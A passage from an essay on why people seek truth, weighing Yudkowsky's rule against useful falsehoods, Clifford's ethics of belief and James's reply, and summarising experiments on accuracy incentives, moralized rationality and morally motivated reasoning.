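Yudkowsky doesn't accept that conclusion. In "Something to Protect" he writes that, however much you profess to love usefulness, "you should never actually end up deliberately believing a useful false statement". He introduces the rule with "of course" and doesn't argue for it.

The rule seems to conflict with the slogan "Rational agents should WIN", from an essay he posted the next day, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). In the puzzle it discusses, a being called Omega, which has predicted people's choices correctly 100 times, offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if Omega predicted that you would take only that box, and is empty if not. Many philosophers say you should take both, because the contents are already fixed. Yudkowsky would take only the second box, because people who do that leave with a million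 dollars. He writes that "every rule is up for grabs, except the rule of winning."

If every rule is open to revision, the ban on useful falsehoods should be too. Yudkowsky avoids the conflict in this puzzle by separating the act from the belief. A critic tells him that to take one box, he must unreasonably believe that his choice affects what is inside. He replies that he can take the one box without believing this. Omega rewards only the choice, so he can win and keep his beliefs accurate.

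A commenter on "Why Truth?" was losing an argument with someone who claimed that a job applicant does better by overestimating her chances, because she then seems confident at the interview. Another commenter suggested asking what causes the benefit. The employer sees her manner, not her probability estimate. She might get the same manner from practice, or from correcting an estimate that was too low, and then she wouldn't need the false belief.

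This is a good reply, but the same commenter admitted that it doesn't cover every case. Self-deception might be the easiest way to seem confident, and the false belief might do little harm. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out either, because it assumes that looking at the evidence doesn't affect whether the chosen act succeeds. An applicant who learns that her chances are poor may interview worse because she knows it.

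There are still strong practical reasons against deceiving oneself. An applicant who convinces herself that she is nearly certain to get the job may stop applying for others, because she can't easily confine the false belief to the interview. And to know that a falsehood is worth believing, she has to know the truth first, which makes the falsehood hard to believe. These reasons support a firm habit of avoiding useful falsehoods, perhaps one that allows no exceptions because people are bad at recognizing them. But they don't show that exceptions never exist. Yudkowsky's "never" must therefore draw on something besides usefulness, and in the same essay he says that an adept rationalist also values truth for moral reasons and because it is fun to have.

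In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly raised a deeper objection, arguing that evidence gives people reasons for belief even when the belief serves none of their goals. One of his examples is someone who hasn't seen a film and would rather not know how it ends. If a friend accidentally tells her the ending, she has a good reason to believe it, even though believing it spoils the film for her. So the reasons that evidence gives for a belief don't seem to come from the belief's usefulness.

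A defender of usefulness could say that the *habit* of believing the evidence is useful overall, even if it isn't in this case. But the habit's benefits on other occasions seem irrelevant to whether the friend's remark is good evidence about the film. Kelly's argument weakens usefulness more as an account of what people should believe than as a motive for finding things out, because the filmgoer has a reason to believe what she has heard but still no reason to ask.

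### Paying people to be right

If practical stakes make people think more accurately, paying them for correct answers should improve their accuracy. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans, reported in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023). In the first, 462 people judged whether each of 16 political headlines was accurate. Half the headlines were true. Half appealed more to Democrats and half more to Republicans. The researchers offered a random half of the participants up to a dollar, depending on how many headlines they judged correctly.

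The paid group averaged 11.01 correct answers, compared with 10.43 for the unpaid group. Partisan bias, the tendency to accept more headlines that suit one's own party than headlines that suit the other, was 31% smaller in the paid group. Most of the change came from true headlines that suited the other party. Paid participants accepted 52% of these, and unpaid participants accepted 38%.

In the second experiment, with 998 people, the researchers paid some participants to pick out stories that their political allies would like. The accuracy score was the number of true headlines a person accepted minus the number of false headlines they accepted. People paid only for accuracy scored 3.01, while those also paid for predicting their allies' tastes scored 2.42. A practical goal can distract people from the truth if it rewards them for knowing what others will like.

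People in the paid groups might only have been guessing what fact-checkers would say. To test this, the researchers gave some participants in the fourth experiment a short text about how much people value accuracy, and promised them feedback but no money. These participants accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group. This makes guessing a less likely explanation, though payment had the larger effect.

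The headlines in those experiments came from the news, so participants may already have known something about them. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, used 20 politically sensitive claims based on academic findings that few people would have seen. They reversed half the claims to make them false. Their three studies included 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans.

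In the first study, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each mistake, and partisan bias fell by 33.5%. The second study raised both amounts to $1.50, but bias fell by only 21.6% compared with a group on flat pay. The remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each in lost bonuses. In the third, participants could avoid any risk by rating a claim false, which neither earned nor lost them money. Substantial bias remained even when wrongly rating a claim true cost three times what correctly rating one true earned.

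Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants sincerely believed their wrong answers. Paying people can make them more careful or more honest about what they know, but they still won't know whether an unfamiliar claim is true. The researchers caution that some of the academic findings might be wrong or out of date, although this wouldn't affect their measure of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

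These results support a modest version of Yudkowsky's view. Having something to gain made people somewhat more accurate, but raising the stakes fifteenfold did not remove their bias. The experiments leave his argument about the outside check mostly untested, because they measured how people judge when they expect a reward rather than how they learn from past failures, as an engineer does from airplanes that have crashed.

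## Moral duty: believing that one ought to seek truth

A false belief sometimes harms other people but not the person who holds it. Usefulness then gives that person little reason to check the belief, and curiosity may not either. The case for a moral duty to seek truth is strongest in these situations. The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford made that case in an essay. He presented it to the Metaphysical Society in 1876 and published it in a different form in 1877, according to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*.

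### The shipowner

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He suspects that it isn't safe and that he ought to pay for an overhaul. But he tells himself that it has survived many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that he shouldn't doubt the honesty of builders. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes it is sound. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

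Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity is no excuse, because he came to his belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, since he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

One could object that the owner's fault lies in his action rather than his belief, since he could have believed the ship was sound and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that he should have inspected her whatever he believed, but replies that a person who already holds a strong belief can't investigate as fairly as one in real doubt.

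He then extends the duty to everyone, including the villager who talks in the alehouse and the mother who passes her beliefs on to her children. A belief held on poor evidence may do no direct harm, but it makes the believer more credulous, and people who live among the credulous stop taking care to tell the truth. He compares this to theft, where the lost money may matter less than someone having become a thief. He concludes that nobody, anywhere, is ever right to believe something "upon insufficient evidence".

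The argument is strongest for the shipowner, because lives depend on his belief and he loses nothing if he is wrong. He doesn't care enough about the emigrants to have a practical reason to inspect the hull, so a moral duty is needed. The argument is weaker for trivial beliefs. Suppose a woman believes that her grandfather once met a famous singer because of one vague family story. To condemn her, Clifford has to assume that carelessness about small things spreads to large ones, and he supports this only with analogies. Many people are careless about small things but careful about important ones, such as those who read horoscopes but still have their brakes checked.

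### James's reply

Twenty years later the American philosopher William James, in *The Will To Believe*, defended a right to believe without sufficient evidence when facing what he called a genuine option. This is a choice between two possibilities that both seem live to the person choosing. The choice must also be forced, meaning unavoidable, and momentous, like an offer to join a North Pole expedition that won't be repeated. If we can't settle a genuine option on intellectual grounds, he argues, our "passional nature" may and must do so.

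His main example is religious faith. Someone who waits for proof avoids the risk of believing a falsehood but, if the religion is true, misses the truth. James therefore denies that suspending judgment is neutral. In a passage reproduced in Broadview Press' *The True and the Useful* (2011), he describes the skeptic's rule as "intellect with one passion laying down its law". The passion is the fear of error, and James asks why it should count for more than the hope of being right.

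This doesn't help the shipowner, because an inspection could have settled his question. It doesn't justify wishful thinking in the laboratory either. James says a chemist can spend a year testing a hypothesis and give it up without great loss, so her choice isn't momentous.

But James identifies a weakness in Clifford's rule, which a person could obey perfectly by believing nothing. A duty to seek truth has to include gaining true beliefs as well as avoiding false ones. Clifford partly allows for this when he says that people may act on probabilities before they are entitled to believe, since acting often produces the missing evidence. Thinking in probabilities narrows the dispute further, because someone who gives a doctrine a 30% chance has neither accepted nor dismissed it. But she still has to decide whether to live by it, and James could say that evidence can't settle that decision.

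### A duty because everyone gains

One reader of *Why Truth?* argued that seeking truth is a moral and civic duty because people who understand the world better choose better goals as well as better means, which benefits everyone.

In the book text, at Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky counts this argument as moral because of how it makes people treat one another, although it looks like an argument from usefulness. A curious person wants to look behind the curtain herself, but a person who feels a duty to look is likely to think that others should look too, and to scold them if they deliberately shut their eyes. Someone who believes that society depends on truth-seeking will do the same.

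The classification makes sense because what is useful to society may not be useful to the individual. A voter who spends a month studying a tax proposal does all the work but receives a tiny share of the benefit, so studying it isn't in her self-interest. The same is true for every other voter. Reminding them that truth is useful won't change this, but a shared expectation that citizens should inform themselves might.

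Another commenter drew a distinction that the classification hides, between people who morally value rationality itself and people who morally value a particular result and treat rationality as a tool for achieving it. The commenter thought effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, were in the second group. A doctor who believes she owes her patients an accurate diagnosis also has a duty of the second kind. She will often find out that she was wrong when her patients fail to recover, so she keeps the outside check that Yudkowsky values in practical truth-seeking.

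A duty based on public benefit can also favor keeping people from the truth. One reader suggested that, since knowing about biases can hurt people, those fit to learn about them should stop everyone else from doing so. Clifford would object, but someone who values truth only for its effects on society would have to ask whether the reader was right about the effects.

### Three worries about duty

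Yudkowsky says he doesn't reject the moral ideal but thinks it "invites certain kinds of trouble". One is a readiness to blame others. He presents this as a mark of moral motivation, without calling it a fault. Clifford would welcome it, because the emigrants need somebody to hold the shipowner to account. Such blame does harm when the people doing the blaming have the wrong idea of good thinking.

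Yudkowsky thinks this is fairly likely because people can learn almost any rule as a duty. He writes that a moral duty to be rational has "all the dreadful degrees of freedom of an arbitrary tribal custom". A tribe could require its members to eat with the left hand or with the right, and nothing would show that it had chosen the wrong one. Similarly, a group could teach that rational people never show emotion, and its members would feel they were behaving well whenever they kept a straight face.

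He also worries that people who reach a wrong answer will insist that they followed the rules, when they should be learning from the mistake. Clifford's standard seems to encourage this, because he judges a belief by how the person came to it and not by whether it is true. That is a fair way to assign blame, since a careful inspector can miss a hidden crack, but it also gives people a ready defense for every error.

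Clifford's rule partly guards against this. He says that inquiry is never finished, and that if earlier work doesn't resolve a new doubt, that work was incomplete. A sunken ship should raise such a doubt about the inspection, so a person who defends her procedure and changes nothing is misusing the rule. It is still tempting to misuse it, particularly for the dutiful inquirer of "The Meditation on Curiosity", who cares more about having investigated than about finding out the answer.

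### Spock's arithmetic

Yudkowsky's example of duty gone wrong is Mr. Spock, the science officer of the starship *Enterprise*. Spock stays calm even when it makes no sense to, and he gives very exact probabilities that are badly wrong. Yudkowsky imagines him saying that the ship has a 2.234% chance of surviving a black hole, although it survives such dangers nine times out of ten.

Yudkowsky says Spock's figure is off by "two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100. The chances of survival, 90% and 2.234%, differ by a factor of about 40, while the chances of destruction, 10% and 97.766%, differ by a factor of only about 10. Comparing odds gives the same factor for survival and destruction. Spock's figure means odds of about 44 to 1 against survival, but judging by the record, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor, so he is wrong by a factor of about 390.

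Spock makes his error worse by giving four digits, which implies that he knows the chance to within a thousandth of a percentage point when he is off by almost 88 points. If he had said "about 2%", he would have been just as inaccurate but would have claimed less precision.

Several readers defended Spock. One suggested that the ship does blow up in 98 universes out of 100, and that viewers see only the other two. Another pointed out that Spock could never have observed a failure because it would have killed him. This is a good objection to judging him by his own memories. If the true chance of survival were 2.234%, only about one crew in 90,000 would live through three such trips, but every surviving crew would remember three successes out of three. To test Spock's figures properly, someone at headquarters would have to count the ships that never came back.

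A third reader recalled a *Star Trek* computer game in which Captain Kirk remarks that Spock's odds sound better than usual. Spock explains that he has started accounting for Kirk's history of beating the odds. Yudkowsky wants this kind of correction, which the Spock in his example never makes. However, a fictional character can only illustrate the worry. Spock's writers needed long odds for drama, and a real person could make the same mistake without any sense of duty, because nobody had taught them to check their forecasts.

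### Why some rules remain

Despite these worries, Yudkowsky keeps a place for duty-like rules in both versions of the essay. He thinks that to reason better than hunter-gatherers did, people need deliberate beliefs about how to think, and that practice turns these into habits slowly, if at all. In the book text, he says that a bias someone wants to avoid will therefore first appear in their deliberate thinking as "a professed duty of avoidance".

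A forecaster who is usually too confident might make it a rule to think of one way she could be wrong before giving any probability above 90%. At first the rule is a chore, and she follows it because she has told herself she must. After several hundred forecasts, she may do it out of habit. She can also compare her forecasts with what happened, and drop the rule if it hasn't improved her calibration, the match between her stated probabilities and how often the events occur.

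Until she has those results, she is taking the rule on trust, much as she would a tribal custom. RickJS, an early commenter, wrote that morality is for people who can't work out the probable consequences of their actions. He included himself, but said he mostly judged by consequences when he could estimate them well. A beginner at forecasting also has to rely on rules until she can estimate consequences well, and she may think she can do so before she actually can.

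### The charge of hypocrisy

One reader of "Why Truth?", who admitted to having "a serious problem with hypocrites", accused Yudkowsky of moralizing. The reader said that Yudkowsky distrusts morality as a motive yet publishes essays arguing that everyone should think rationally.

People can give advice without moralizing. A swimming coach can tell people how to breathe without thinking it morally wrong to breathe differently. Yudkowsky similarly ends the book text by saying that *if* we want the truth, some ways of thinking are more effective than others for finding it. It is also not hypocritical to distrust a motive that one shares.

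His style supports the charge more than his argument does. He introduces curiosity with the words "It is written", and he tells someone who fears a cool iron that "the Way opposes your fear". When a reader asked who had written it, another answered, "By Eliezer." The scriptural language is partly a joke, but it also makes techniques sound like commandments, which is how he fears people will treat them. The reader who made the charge thought that morality was a good motive when combined with others, which is close to Yudkowsky's position at the end of the revised text.

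### Blame and punishment

Psychologists have tested the first of Yudkowsky's worries, about blame, more directly than the other two. In *Moralized Rationality*, Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) ran eight studies of people who think everyone morally ought to base beliefs on logic and evidence. The researchers call this conviction moralized rationality and measured it with nine statements, such as "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs." Six other statements measured how much people personally valued being rational. The two attitudes overlapped only partly, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.42. Many people therefore care about being rational without thinking irrational people are immoral.

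In the sixth study, 579 people read about a man called John and rated him on a seven-point scale from praise to blame, with higher scores meaning more blame. In some versions, John chose an investment by astrology, treated an illness with homeopathy or accepted the biblical account of creation. In others, he relied on financial information, ordinary medicine or the theory of evolution. People who scored one standard deviation above average on moralized rationality gave the irrational John 3.97 and the rational John 2.23. People one standard deviation below average gave 3.41 and 2.60, a gap less than half as large.

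The astrology and homeopathy stories ended well for John, but strong moralizers still judged him more harshly for being irrational. Clifford likewise condemned the shipowner even if his ship comes home safely.

In the seventh study, 253 people read about a doctor who advised a devout Christian patient to pray, either because he expected prayer to work as a placebo or because he believed that God answers the faithful. Strong moralizers' desire to punish him averaged 3.96 out of 7 if he believed in the prayer and 2.22 if he didn't. Weak moralizers averaged 2.28 and 2.02. The advice was the same in both versions, so the strong moralizers wanted to punish him for his reason for giving it, though even their higher average was just below the middle of the scale.

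These differences remained after the researchers controlled for how much participants personally valued rationality. The results support Yudkowsky's claim that people with a sense of duty extend it to others. Some of the blame may be deserved, though, since a patient has reason to worry about a doctor who expects God to heal the sick.

The fifth study offers weak evidence on whether people who moralize rationality think better or worse themselves. Among about 180 people, those who moralized rationality more believed slightly less in things like astrology and psychics (a correlation of −0.18). The correlation between these beliefs and the personal importance of being rational was −0.25. The difference between the two correlations could easily be chance in a sample this small, but the study gives no sign that a sense of duty makes people more gullible, or that it protects them better than simply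 wanting to be rational.

The last study offers some support for the civic argument. Ståhl and colleagues asked 311 students and university staff how they would divide $50 among six invented charities. Each additional point of moralized rationality went with about $2 more for a charity that fights irrational beliefs. Each additional point of personal importance went with about $1 more, which fell just short of statistical significance. People who see rationality as a duty may be more willing to pay for something that benefits everyone.

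### Sharing hostile news

The political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his colleague Antoine Marie doubted that moralizing rationality would make people more careful about what they share. Marie's blog post *Moralizing rationality... is associated with more sharing of hostile and false political headlines* describes their three surveys of 4,800 Americans. People who moralized rationality more were more willing to share hostile news about the opposing party, including stories the researchers knew to be false.

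The associations were small. A person one standard deviation higher in moralized rationality was 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations more willing to share the false stories about the other side. Much of this seems to reflect a desire for status. The associations shrank by 54% to 90% when Marie and Petersen controlled for how much people used moral talk to impress or put down others and how much they would risk for status. Marie adds that not everyone who moralizes rationality is seeking status.

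Intellectually humble people, who are aware that their intuitions can be wrong and that other people's views are often worth trusting, tended to share these stories less. In the one survey that also measured belief, they were less likely to believe the false stories about their opponents, while moralizers were neither more nor less likely to believe them. Moralizers were also somewhat more willing to share neutral news about animal biology, so some of them may share more of everything.

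The results fit Yudkowsky's comparison with tribal custom, since they suggest that some people use rationality as a badge in political fights. But they don't show that a sense of duty made anyone behave worse. People who enjoy such fights may instead talk about evidence because it makes them look good. And people who agree that irrational beliefs are immoral may not notice their own.

Yudkowsky claims that duty *causes* people to defend mistakes they could learn from. To test this, researchers would have to strengthen the sense of duty in some people and curiosity or practical aims in others, have them all make predictions, and then see who adjusted after being wrong. Ståhl and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read about a rational or an irrational person, but they measured participants' existing moral convictions without trying to change them.

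### When other duties pull the other way

Making belief a moral matter carries a further risk that Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. Loyalty and hope can also seem like duties, and they may favor a belief that the evidence doesn't support. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave each of 839 Americans one of six stories about such a conflict. In one, a newlywed learns that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce. Participants estimated what a perfectly detached artificial intelligence would conclude from everything he knew, and then what he ought to believe. On average, they thought the marriage had a 49% chance of lasting based on the evidence, but that he ought to believe the chance was 68%.

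Across all six stories, 53% of participants recommended a more hopeful belief than the one they considered most accurate. About 17% recommended a belief more hopeful than they thought the evidence could support. The newlywed might have a practical reason for optimism, since it could help the marriage last. But participants also recommended more optimism about a friend accused of possessing cocaine, even though trusting him could not change whether he was guilty. The gap was smaller in that story, where participants put the most accurate estimate of his innocence at 39% and recommended 44%.

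People make similar allowances for themselves. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) asked participants about propositions such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. When participants said their evidence didn't favor a proposition, they believed it 17% of the time. That rose to 43% for the fifth of beliefs they considered most morally valuable, and they generally felt justified. The analysis was exploratory and relied on participants' own assessments of their evidence, which they may have judged badly. Still, it suggests that some people knowingly depart from the evidence and think they are right to, so telling them that belief is a moral matter may not persuade them to follow it. If the participants judged the evidence correctly, someone who accepts Clifford's rule would have to tell the newlywed that his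 marriage is about as likely to fail as to last.
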